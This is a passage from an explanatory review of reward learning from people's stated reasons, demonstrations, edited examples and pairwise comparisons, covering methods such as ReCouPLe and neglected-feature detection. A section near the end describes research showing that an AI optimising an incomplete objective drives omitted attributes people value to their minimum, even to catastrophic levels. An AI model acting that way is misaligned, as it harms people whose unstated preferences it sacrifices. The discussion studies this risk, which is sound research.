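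Peng and colleagues reused these messages to test their own method, after GPT-4 had converted each one into a list of relevant features. The full method again learned faster than ordinary comparisons over 20 sets of preferences. But the inference that unmentioned features didn't matter must often have been wrong. The game drew each of the eight weights from five values, including zero. If the five values were equally likely, 6.4 of the eight features mattered on average, but a message such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops" names only two. The method may have succeeded because concentrating on the strongest preferences was still useful, or because the questions about single features compensated for the false swaps.

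### Treating the stated feature as a clue

A learner can also use the answer without assuming that everything else is irrelevant. In an earlier method, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two simulated drives and asked which they preferred and which feature was most responsible. They modelled the second answer as a noisy choice too:

P(f) ∝ exp(β |w_f Δ_f|).

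Here w_f is the weight of feature f and Δ_f is the difference between the two drives in that feature. (One version of the formula in the paper omits the absolute value around the weight, which would make a strongly disliked feature an unlikely answer.)

Suppose a traveller compares two flights, and the airline contributes 3 to the difference in reward, the price 2 and the number of stops 0.1. With β = 1, the traveller names them with probabilities of about 70%, 26% and 4%. The answer "airline" therefore lowers the estimate for price without setting it to zero.

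Ten students with driving experience answered 20 questions with an extra question about features and 20 without it, based on their own preferences. In new situations, they chose the drive based on the answers with the extra question 74% of the time. This study is more realistic than the mushroom study because the students judged the results by their own preferences, but it is small, and the extra question also meant collecting an additional answer each time.

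In a pilot, people also seemed to compare drives more consistently when they had to name a feature. The estimated noise parameter, for which higher values mean fewer errors, rose from 1.6 to 5.65. For two drives whose rewards differ by 0.5, these values correspond to 69% and 94% correct choices. However, the algorithm had selected different pairs for the two conditions, and those with feature questions differed in fewer respects, so they may simply have been easier. (The next section covers how to choose which comparison to ask.)

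Basu and colleagues also let people answer "I don't know" to the feature question. This option improved learning in simulation, presumably because a forced answer is mostly noise when several features contribute equally.

A learner that draws conclusions from what people leave unsaid assumes that they choose their words to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) examined the risk of making this assumption about demonstrations rather than stated reasons. They proved that a robot that mistakes a teacher for someone simply doing the task does at least as well as one that mistakes someone simply doing the task for a teacher.

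The proof takes three steps, under the assumptions that each robot responds optimally to the kind of person it expects and that teaching never makes a person less helpful to the literal robot:

1. With someone who teaches, the robot that expects teaching does at least as well as the literal one.
2. The literal robot does at least as well with someone who teaches as with someone who doesn't.
3. With someone who doesn't teach, the literal robot does at least as well as the one that expects teaching.

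The result follows from the second and third steps. Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations from 60 people who moved through a grid of safe and dangerous tiles, some of whom knew that a learner would see their path. Even when people were trying to teach, a robot that expected teaching did slightly worse than one that took the demonstrations literally, though the difference was not significant. Nobody has shown that the same holds for spoken reasons, but this finding is a good argument for treating an expert's silence about a feature as weak evidence.

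### Turning a reason into a direction

Both methods above need a list of named features. ReCouPLe (Reason-based Confusion Mitigation in Preference Learning), which Hwang and colleagues tested on the two cubes, accepts a reason written as an ordinary sentence, such as "the cube is larger".

A frozen language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into another vector ψ. A trainable network φ turns a recorded episode τ into a vector of the same dimension. The reward is the inner product φ(τ)·θ, so an episode scores highly if its vector points in the same direction as the task's.

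ReCouPLe splits the episode's numbers into a part along the direction of the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ. In an invented two-dimensional example, ψ = (1, 0), θ = (0.8, 0.6), and the network maps episode A to (3, 1) and episode B to (1, 2).

| Episode | Reward along the reason | Remaining reward | Total |
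|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Difference | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training would use only the total difference of 1.0. ReCouPLe instead trains r∥ to predict the choice by itself and restricts r⊥, in one of two ways:

- The equality version penalises any difference in r⊥ between the two episodes. In the example, the penalty is (−0.6)² = 0.36.
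- The inequality version only encourages the difference in r∥ to exceed the difference in r⊥, and also trains the total reward on the choice.

Another term stops r∥ from making up nearly all of the reward. After training, the learned reward takes only the episode and the task description as input.

The equality version, like the swaps, assumes that nothing outside the stated reason affects the preference. The inequality version assumes only that the stated reason contributed the most.

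The sentence "the cube is larger" doesn't by itself specify what size looks like. If the larger cube were red in every episode, the network could place redness along the direction of the reason and fit the data perfectly. Sharing the reason across several tasks helps. In the training data, the larger cube was red for picking and pulling but blue for placing and pushing. An ordinary reward model can learn to favour red in one task and blue in another, but ReCouPLe has to fit all of these choices along one shared direction, which is much easier with size than with colour. Hwang and colleagues always trained it on tasks with opposite correlations, so their results don't show that a reason would help if the correlation were the same in every task.

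### Swapped colours and a new task

The table shows how often each reward model gave the higher reward to the correct episode after the colour swap, averaged over three training runs. In some versions the model received the cubes' colour, size and position as numbers, and in others it received images.

| Reward model | Picking, numbers, 2 tasks | Placing, numbers, 2 tasks | Picking, images, 2 tasks | Picking, images, 4 tasks |
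|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one task only | 0.540 | 0.830 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Comparisons, all tasks | 0.600 | 0.820 | 0.167 | 0.533 |
| Reason as an extra score | 0.620 | 0.800 | 0.290 | 0.807 |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.707 | 0.960 |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 0.633 | 0.807 | 0.433 | 0.960 |

The "extra score" model adapts the method of Peng and colleagues. It treats the reason as a single feature and learns to score the preferred episode higher on that feature. It doesn't restrict the rest of the reward or use swaps, so its results don't test the swaps.

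Hwang and colleagues report that ReCouPLe achieves up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of the baselines under distribution shift. This matches the first column if the baseline is a model trained on one task (0.820 against 0.540). Against the models trained on the same two tasks, the ratio is between 1.3 and 1.4, though it is larger with images. ReCouPLe didn't always score highest. With numbers as input and four tasks, its equality version scored 0.860 on pulling, compared with 0.907 for ordinary comparisons.

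Most of the benefit came from restricting the remainder of the reward. Without that restriction, average accuracy after the colour swap fell from 0.872 to 0.726 with two tasks. Rewarding the stated feature is therefore not enough, because colour can still influence the remainder.

These cubes suit the equality version because size was the only reason for every choice. In another test, the preferred episodes had one background colour and the others had another, and the reasons varied from pair to pair. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the inequality version did better, scoring 0.793 and 0.900 on the two tasks, while the equality version scored 0.713 and 0.760. A model trained on comparisons alone scored 0.233 and 0.113. The inequality version's weaker inference from silence therefore seems safer when several features matter.

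Hwang and colleagues also tested whether reasons carry over to a new task. They trained the reward models to judge how a robot arm pushes a puck, pushes it past a wall, and lifts it over a wall. The new task was to lift and place the puck with no wall in the way. The equality version reached an accuracy of 0.663 and the inequality version 0.627, compared with 0.553 for the best baseline. The reported gain was larger for the policies trained on these rewards, which performed up to twice as well as the baselines. Even an accuracy of 0.663 is not far above chance, so the transferred reward was still rather poor.

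### Where the reasons come from

No person supplied any of ReCouPLe's reasons. In the cube tasks, every pair came with the same correct sentence. In the puck tasks, a program picked a component of the true reward at random, favoring those that contributed more to the difference between the two episodes. It then attached a prepared sentence for that component, such as "lifts puck cleanly". This imitates a person who sometimes names a secondary reason but never names an irrelevant one or misunderstands their own choice.

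Within these limits, the method still worked with imperfect data. When the researchers replaced the single sentence about size with 16 different wordings, picking accuracy after the colour swap rose from 0.820 to 0.867. When only a quarter of the pairs came with reasons, accuracy was 0.783, so people might not have to explain every choice.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), human annotators chose the better drive in each of 350 pairs of simulated off-road drives and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". A network learned to predict both the choice and the reasons from a shared internal representation. The researchers then added the network's reward, with a small weight, to an ordinary reward for reaching the goal without a collision.

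They also tried a simple regulariser that uses no reasons and instead penalises large rewards and abrupt changes in reward from one step to the next. Three annotators compared the resulting drives without knowing which policy had produced each one.

| Training of the reward model | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Annotators' preference rate, weight 0.1 | Annotators' preference rate, weight 0.2 |
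|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices and regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped compared with choices alone, but regularisation helped at least as much and required no extra work from the annotators. Adding reasons to regularisation made little difference to the annotators' preferences and had mixed effects on success. One likely explanation is that the network only has to predict the reasons and can still base its reward on something else, much like the "extra score" model in the cube tests. The experiment also had no planted spurious feature that changed between training and testing, so it didn't test reasons where they should be most useful.

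## Finding features the teacher neglected and asking about them

People leave features out of their demonstrations as well as out of the reasons they give. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and not hitting anything, so the cup passes close to the laptop in some demonstrations and far from it in others. The person may care about the laptop but be too busy with the cup to steer around it consistently. If so, a learner that concludes the laptop doesn't matter drops a causal feature rather than picking up a spurious one.

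### Weight and attention

Reward learning from demonstrations usually assumes that people are equally careful about every feature. Merker and colleagues instead give each feature its own attention parameter. The probability that a person demonstrates the path τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the path, wᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how reliably their demonstrations reflect it.

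Weight and attention enter the formula only as the product βᵢwᵢ. A weight of 2 with an attention of 0.5 therefore gives every path the same probability as a weight of 0.5 with an attention of 2. If either number is zero, the feature has no influence on the path, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't show which one is zero.

A question can separate them because it changes attention and leaves the weight alone. The numbers below are invented.

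| Attitude to the laptop | Weight | Attention at first | Product at first | Attention after the question | Product after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares and steers around it | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cares but neglects it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Doesn't care | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Merker and colleagues call the question a causal intervention for this reason. The logic depends on the question changing only what people attend to. But someone who doesn't care about the laptop may hear that the robot is unsure about it, assume they should avoid it, and do so.

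### Detecting neglect from variation

The robot can't ask about everything, so it first looks for features the teacher may have neglected. If a person reliably keeps the cup away from the laptop, the distance between the two objects should vary less from one demonstration to the next than if they don't. The method therefore computes the variance of each feature across the demonstrations.

Some features naturally vary more than others, so a feature's raw variance is hard to interpret without a baseline. Merker and colleagues simulate a kind of demonstrator for every possible subset of features, one who attends closely to the features in the subset and ignores the rest. With four features, there are 16 kinds of demonstrator, and eight of them attend to any given feature. The researchers then repeatedly sample ten simulated demonstrations to estimate how much each feature tends to vary when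 demonstrators attend to it and when they ignore it.

Bayes' rule turns the observed variances into a probability for each set of neglected features. Suppose the variance of the laptop distance is three times as likely if the teacher neglected that feature as if they attended to it, and the variance of the cup's tilt is nine times as likely if they attended to it as if they neglected it. If every set is equally probable beforehand, the probability of neglect is 0.75 for the laptop distance and 0.1 for the tilt. The most probable set contains only the laptop distance, with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 ≈ 0.68, so the robot asks about it.

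The calculation treats the variances as independent, although Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated. In a small workspace, for example, moving away from the laptop may mean moving towards the person beside the table.

A more basic weakness is that a feature can stay steady without the teacher attending to it. Merker and colleagues list features that stay constant during teaching as one cause of underspecification. If the laptop always stands in a far corner, its distance from the cup may hardly vary, and the test will count that feature as well taught. The test therefore suits features that varied while the teacher was attending to something else, but it can't find features that the training situations never put to use. It also doesn't expose a spurious feature such as the bowl that always stood beside the cup in the CIVIL experiments, because that would look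 well taught too.

### A language model removes irrelevant features

The distance to an apple on the table will also vary widely, because most people don't care about it. We can't tell the apple from the neglected laptop by variance alone, so a language model, GPT-5.2, first removes the features it classifies as irrelevant. It receives a description of the task and the full list of features, and classifies them one at a time.

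The model is prompted to judge whether "a typical human" would consider the feature necessary for the task. It should answer yes only if ignoring the feature would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and no if that is unclear.

The method relies largely on this filter to separate indifference from neglect. The robot asks about features that varied a lot and that the language model classifies as relevant, and it assumes in its question that they matter. A person who is indifferent to a feature can show this only in the new demonstrations, by continuing to ignore the feature after the robot has mentioned it.

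Sparing people pointless questions is a better reason for the filter than the growth in possible sets, which Merker and colleagues say also makes it essential. The number of possible sets does grow exponentially with the number of features, but the method needs only the most probable set. When the features are independent and the filter gives each a separate yes or no, the method can find that set by deciding on each feature separately.

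### The question and the new demonstrations

The robot uses a template to ask its question, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." It then requests new demonstrations that take this feature into account.

Simply adding these to the old demonstrations could mislead an ordinary learner. A person who focuses on the laptop may let the cup tilt, and the learner would take that as evidence that the tilt matters less than it had seemed. The method therefore sets the attention parameter β separately for each group, low for the laptop and high for everything else in the old demonstrations, and the reverse in the new ones. The learner then looks for the single set of weights w that makes both groups most probable. In effect, it learns about the tilt from the old demonstrations and about the laptop from the new ones.

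Merker and colleagues first tested this on a simulated arm carrying coffee. The four features that mattered were the distances to a laptop and a person, the height above the table and the cup's tilt. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, and then up to five more in response to questions. The researchers scored a learned reward by averaging the true reward of the 20 test paths it rated highest, scaled by the difference between the best and worst test paths.

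The method outperformed requests about randomly chosen features, no matter which single feature the teacher had neglected. It also did better when the teacher had neglected two features, though by varying amounts. When the researchers added the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as irrelevant features, the method did at least as well as random requests. Neglecting the height above the table did little harm to begin with, because paths that were good on the other three features tended to be good on height too.

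These teachers suited the detector well because each either attended fully to a feature or ignored it completely, as did the simulated demonstrators used to compute the reference variances. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that real attention can be partial and can change within a single demonstration.

### Twelve people guiding a real arm

In a study with a real robot, 12 people gave new demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand as it carried a mug of coffee. They did this under three conditions: without guidance, after the robot showed the path it currently rated best, and after hearing which feature the robot was uncertain about. In each condition, each participant gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The neglected feature was the distance to a person in one task and the distance to the laptop in the other. The researchers combined the new demonstrations with a fixed set of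 initial ones.

The scaled reward rose by 0.021 with the explanation, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot's own attempt. The explanation did significantly better than either alternative (p < .001 for both), but the gain is only about 2% of the difference between the best and worst test paths.

Most of the advantage came from the weighting of old and new demonstrations. The researchers applied it only in the explanation condition, reasoning that they knew what people were attending to only in that condition. Without the weighting, the explanation condition's +0.021 became −0.017, about the same as the other two conditions. With the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ .183). An explanation seems to justify the weighting, but the study doesn't establish that explanations produce better demonstrations.

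The explanation did change what people concentrated on. Merker and colleagues asked which features participants had emphasised in each of the 24 tasks per condition:

| Guidance | Only the neglected feature | The neglected feature and others | Only other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| The robot's own attempt | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| Explanation | 12 | 11 | 1 |

After watching the robot, people missed the neglected feature in 9 of 24 tasks. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* similarly found that people have trouble naming the cause of a failure from the failed behaviour alone.

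However, people who knew which feature to focus on disagreed about what to do with it. The average distance to the person beside the table was almost the same with the explanation (0.418) as without guidance (0.412), but the standard deviation rose from 0.022 to 0.099. Some participants took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer than before. Others moved as far away as they could. People can't tell from a feature's name which value is best, and Merker and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour.

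Participants already knew all four objectives, including keeping the mug away from electronics and people, and the researchers repeated them before each condition. No participant was supposed to be indifferent to any objective, so the study did not test whether questions reveal true indifference. It also did not test the detection of neglected features, because the explanation always named the right feature. The researchers propose asking people whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations, which would test indifference directly.

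The explanation didn't make teaching noticeably easier. Overall workload was 25.6 out of 100 with the explanation, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after watching the robot's attempt, and the differences weren't significant. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. One person who preferred watching the robot said it let them make the smallest change to an existing path.

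### Choosing comparisons by information gain

Asking for more demonstrations means asking the person to repeat something they had trouble with. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up from October, the robot instead shows the person two paths and asks which is better. The robot has to construct the pair so that the person's choice will be informative.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed how volume removal, an earlier standard for choosing pairs, could fail. Volume removal favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to move and treats any speed from 0 to 10 m/s as equally likely. Asking people to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s would divide the range in half, but few people could tell the difference. Bıyık and colleagues prove that two identical paths get the highest possible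 score under volume removal, although the answer carries no information.

They replace it with information gain, which can be written as

I = H(answer) − E_w[H(answer | w)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights w, averaged over the weights it considers possible. A good question is hard for the robot to predict but easy for the person to answer.

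The table compares three questions for a robot that considers two sets of weights equally likely. The probabilities are invented.

| Pair of paths | P(choose A), weights 1 | P(choose A), weights 2 | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A is better under both | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| A is better under one, B under the other | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

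Information gain is the same quantity as the disagreement score that de Haan and colleagues use to choose expert queries, here applied to a choice between paths. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so the robot picks the best next question, updates its beliefs and repeats. Bıyık and colleagues let the designer assign a penalty to each question, and the robot stops when no question is informative enough to outweigh its penalty. In their tests, the robot learned faster with information gain than with volume removal, and people found the questions easier to answer.

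### A prior that forgets what the demonstrations taught badly

Information gain depends on what the robot already believes. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes a common approach, which derives these initial beliefs from demonstrations and then refines them with comparisons. Demonstrations give a rough idea of the whole task, and comparisons settle specific details. Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations first is more informative than starting with comparisons.

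This approach has trouble with neglected features. If the cup's distance from the laptop varied haphazardly in the demonstrations, the robot infers that the weight on that distance is probably near zero. Two paths that differ only in that distance then look almost equally good under all the weights it considers likely. The robot expects to learn little from comparing them, as with the identical paths in the table, so it tends not to ask about the distance, even though that is the question it most needs to ask.

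Merker and colleagues therefore edit the initial beliefs before the first comparison. They summarise the beliefs about the weights as a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a precision for each weight. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a high precision means a confident belief. The detector and the language model sort the features into three groups, and the edit treats each differently:

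| Feature | Mean of the weight | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | From the demonstrations | From the demonstrations |
| Neglected | 0 | 0, so every allowed value is equally plausible |
| Irrelevant | 0 | High, so the weight stays near 0 |

The robot is then most uncertain about the neglected features. Pairs of paths that differ in those features have the highest information gain, so the robot asks about those pairs without a separate rule.

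The language model classifies each feature ten times, and a feature counts as irrelevant if most of the answers reject it. Its precision is then c × m, where c is the share of answers that rejected it and m is the median precision of the well-taught features. If m = 25, ten rejections give a standard deviation of 0.20 and six give 0.26, so four dissenting answers weaken the pull towards zero only slightly. A feature with only four rejections doesn't count as irrelevant and isn't pulled towards zero at all.

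Each comparison can also come with an explanation that names the neglected features and asks the person to focus on them. The probability of choosing path A over path B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ (φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B))),

the Bradley-Terry model with attention parameters added. Without an explanation, all the βᵢ have the same positive value. With one, the method sets βᵢ to zero for every feature that the explanation doesn't name.

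### Results in simulation

The simulations used the coffee task and a second task in which the arm carries a pointed utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. In each task, four features mattered and four did not. The simulated teacher neglected one or two of the important features, which gives 20 configurations across the two tasks.

On average across all of them, the edited prior without explanations beat the standard method by 13.0% after 5 questions and 11.3% after 10. The largest difference, 30.8%, came after 4 questions in the stove task, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at the person.

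Other variants show where the gain came from. The Gaussian summary alone did worse than the standard method, so the simplification wasn't the source of the improvement. Setting only the irrelevant features near zero helped, but not as much as the full method. Another variant kept the original beliefs and chose the questions most informative about the neglected features. It learned more slowly than the full method, so asking about the right feature isn't enough if the robot starts from a misleading belief about it.

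### A second study with twelve people

In the user study, 12 people compared pairs of simulated paths for the coffee task. Each person answered ten questions in each of two tasks, under all four combinations of prior (standard or edited) and explanation (with or without).

Both the prior and the explanation improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each). They helped about equally on their own, and combining them worked best. With an explanation, people also found the questions easier (p = 0.002) and understood their purpose better (p = 0.026), and their workload fell from about 25 to about 17 out of 100. But they didn't rank the conditions with explanations significantly higher.

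In the simulations, adding an explanation to the standard method eventually made it worse. The results with real people may have differed because a simulated person weighs all the features faithfully without an explanation, while a real person finds this difficult and benefits from looking at one. The study also stopped after ten questions, perhaps before the disadvantages of focusing on one feature could appear.

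The study is stronger evidence for the comparisons than for the method as a whole. Participants gave no demonstrations. A simulated teacher supplied the initial ones, and everyone started from the same beliefs in each task. The significance tests account for differences between people but can't show how the results would vary with other initial demonstrations. The researchers also gave the robot the true division into well-taught, neglected and irrelevant features, so neither the detector nor the filter could make a mistake. As in the earlier study, participants knew the four objectives, so someone who had just read "stay away from the laptop" could answer a question about the laptop by picking the path farther from it.

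Merker and colleagues compared the workload in the explanation conditions with that of the people who had given demonstrations after an explanation in the earlier study:

| Measure (out of 100) | Comparisons | Demonstrations | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

Clicking on a path is clearly less tiring than moving a robot arm, but the difference in overall workload was not significant. With 12 people in each group, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. The groups also came from separate studies and did different amounts of work. One group made 20 comparisons per condition, while the other gave six demonstrations, plus practice.

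### A well-taught feature flagged by mistake

The edited prior discards whatever the robot learned from the demonstrations about a flagged feature, even if the detector flagged it wrongly. Suppose the robot had correctly learned to keep the cup upright, but the detector flags tilt because it happened to vary more than usual in the demonstrations. The edit resets the weight on tilt to zero, and the robot chooses paths as if tilt were unimportant until enough comparisons restore the preference.

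The detector made this kind of error in the simulated coffee task. When the teacher had neglected only the height above the table, it wrongly flagged at least one well-taught feature. Before the first comparison, the method then did worse than a version that was given the neglected feature. But the robot remains uncertain about a wrongly flagged feature, so it has a reason to ask about it.

The harm from missing a neglected feature may last longer, because the robot keeps its misleading belief, treats it as well founded, and so has little reason to ask about it. The detector picks the single most probable set of neglected features, which gives missed features and false flags equal weight. If missed features do more harm, it would make sense to flag doubtful cases too, even if the robot then asks some extra questions. Merker and colleagues suggest updating the division into groups as answers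 arrive, but they haven't tested this.

### Questions about one feature don't teach trade-offs

A robot also needs to know how to trade off distance from the laptop against tilt of the cup. If the explanation directs people to consider only the laptop, the robot can't learn this tradeoff from their answers. In simulations with one neglected feature, the version with explanations did best after a few questions and then got worse.

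The decline occurs because the squares of the weights can add up to at most 1. As people keep choosing the path farther from the laptop, the estimated weight for the laptop grows and the others have to shrink. If the laptop's weight reaches 0.95, the remaining weights can have a combined length of at most √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31. The robot may then spill coffee to gain a few centimetres of distance, although nobody said they wanted that trade.

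In principle, the number of inconsistent answers could indicate the size of the weight, since people make more mistakes about things they care about less. But choosing questions by information gain tends to select easy ones, on which people rarely make mistakes. Suppose a weight of 0.3 leads people to choose the farther path 95% of the time. Under the same model, a weight of 0.9 would raise this to about 99.99%. Ten answers out of ten for the farther path would then be only about 1.7 times as likely with the larger weight, which is weak evidence.

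It would be better to show the person one path farther from the laptop and another that keeps the cup more upright, and ask them to consider both. Two participants in the user study seemed to want this. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest, and the other liked balancing the features. Merker and colleagues propose broadening the explanation once the robot has learned about the neglected feature, but they don't settle when to do this or whether changing the instructions would confuse people.

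Even without an explanation, the available paths may not offer the right contrast. In one test, a real robot arm carried a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a box standing in for a cat. When the initial demonstrations had neglected the cat, the standard method still took the knife closer to the cat after ten comparisons, while the edited prior kept it away from both the cat and the stove. But few paths in the small workspace avoided both, so few pairs could teach the robot to balance the two distances.

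### When the filter discards something the person cares about

The researchers treated the other objects in the kitchen, a mug, a Lego block and a Rubik's cube, as irrelevant, and most people would agree. But a parent whose child has left a half-built Lego model on the counter may care a great deal about where the arm goes. The language model estimates what a typical person would want and rejects features in unclear cases, so it will probably reject the arm's distance from the Lego.

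In the May method, the robot then never asks about the Lego, however much its distance varies. The October method pulls the Lego's weight towards zero without fixing it there, so comparisons in which the parent considers everything can still push it away from zero. But since the robot is confident that the weight is small, it has little reason to choose pairs that test it. If an explanation focuses the parent on the cat, the method also sets the parent's attention to the Lego to zero. It then treats any concern for the Lego that still affects the parent's choice as noise or as a preference about the cat.

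Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse how much harm an omitted feature can do. In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can get a higher score by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective. In any final state the robot settles on, every omitted attribute must therefore be at its minimum.

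Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer values the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best allocation gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only the first two and the others can't fall below zero, the system gives about 7.1 to each of the first two and nothing to the rest, for a total of about 14.1.

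The loss can be much larger if the omitted attributes can fall further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the total value eventually drops below any chosen level if an omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. The result requires that the achievable states above any given level of value form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means the robot can't push any attribute to an extreme while keeping the total value high.

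A robot that picks from a fixed set of paths optimises far less thoroughly than this, and the distance to the Lego doesn't always trade off against the other features. But in a narrow kitchen, keeping a knife away from the cat may well mean moving it towards the Lego. The theorem is a good reason to worry more about a discarded feature as the robot gets better at maximising its reward.

The danger would remain even if the agent kept every feature, because it could still trade them off wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends this model to agents that care about all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which pursuing the agent's objective can still be partly or fully catastrophic.

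Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better if they update the objective as the robot's actions change the world. For the kitchen robot, someone or something would have to notice that the Lego is missing from the objective. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), a language model receives a demonstration and the robot's current estimate of the reward, then suggests a feature that the estimate lacks. It writes code to measure that feature, and the system refits the reward and checks it against the demonstrations. This could restore a discarded feature if the parent had visibly steered around the Lego. It is less promising if the parent cared about the Lego but neglected it while teaching, because the demonstrations would then contain little sign of the preference.

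The system in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* can ask the person which of several preferences they have when its language model is uncertain. The October method already collects ten judgements of each feature, so a split vote could prompt the robot to ask "Does the distance to the Lego matter?" But a model asked about typical people may reject the Lego all ten times and be right about them, in which case the robot wouldn't ask. Merker and colleagues propose asking whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations, but this wouldn't help either if the robot asked only about features that had passed the filter. To find the parent's preference, the robot would have to ask about some features the filter had rejected, so other people would have to answer questions about apples and forks.

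## Training on edited pairs of texts

A person can change what matters in a text without first naming it, so nobody has to list features and risk leaving out something like the parent's Lego. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit film reviews labelled positive or negative. The workers had to revise each review so that the opposite label applied, keep it coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. Some changed the rating from 3 stars to 8, and others added sarcasm or replaced an adjective.

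Edited robot demonstrations change details that shouldn't affect the action and keep the action the same. The workers instead changed the parts of each review that determine its label, so the label flipped. Both kinds of edit make a spurious feature less predictive. Suppose the word "horror" appears mostly in negative reviews. The workers had no reason to remove it, so it stays in the revised reviews, which are positive, and it no longer predicts the label across the original and revised reviews together.

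The final data contained 2,440 reviews with one revision each, and 1,707 of these reviews were for training. Kaushik and colleagues also collected edits for natural language inference, where a system decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. Workers revised the premise to fit each of the other two labels and did the same for the hypothesis, which gave four revisions per pair and 6,664 for training. Workers took about four or five minutes per revision and were paid $0.65 for each.

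The table shows accuracy on original and revised test reviews for three of the five classifiers. The SVM (support vector machine) is a simple model that uses word frequencies, the LSTM is a small neural network, and BERT is a larger network already trained on a lot of text.

| Training reviews | SVM, original / revised | LSTM, original / revised | BERT, original / revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
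| 1,700 revised | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| 3,400 combined | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than chance on revised ones, and training it on twice as many originals hardly helped. Training on both kinds fixed this and lowered its score on the original reviews by less than two points. BERT had much less to gain from training on both.

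The same pool of workers, following the same instructions, revised both the training and test reviews, so some of the improvement may come from learning how these workers edit. Their edits are recognizable, since BERT could tell an original from a revision 77.3% of the time. Data from other sources are a better test. On Amazon, Twitter and Yelp data, training on originals and revisions together beat training on an equal number of originals alone in 14 of 15 comparisons, with gains of 3.6 to 5.1 points for BERT.

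### The same number of examples without edits

The results for inference were less encouraging. With 8,300 training pairs, BERT scored 73.5% on ordinary test pairs when the training data included edits and 77.8% when it didn't. The edits helped only on edited tests, such as pairs with a revised premise, where they raised the score from 44.6% to 64.6%.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether training on the same edits improves accuracy on inference pairs from other kinds of text. They used RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, and ran each training setup 20 times. Adding the edits to the 1,700 original pairs improved accuracy, but training on 8,300 unedited pairs worked just as well as training on 8,300 pairs that included edits. Since writing a new example seems to take workers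 about as long as editing an old one, they saw no obvious value in paying for edits as training data.

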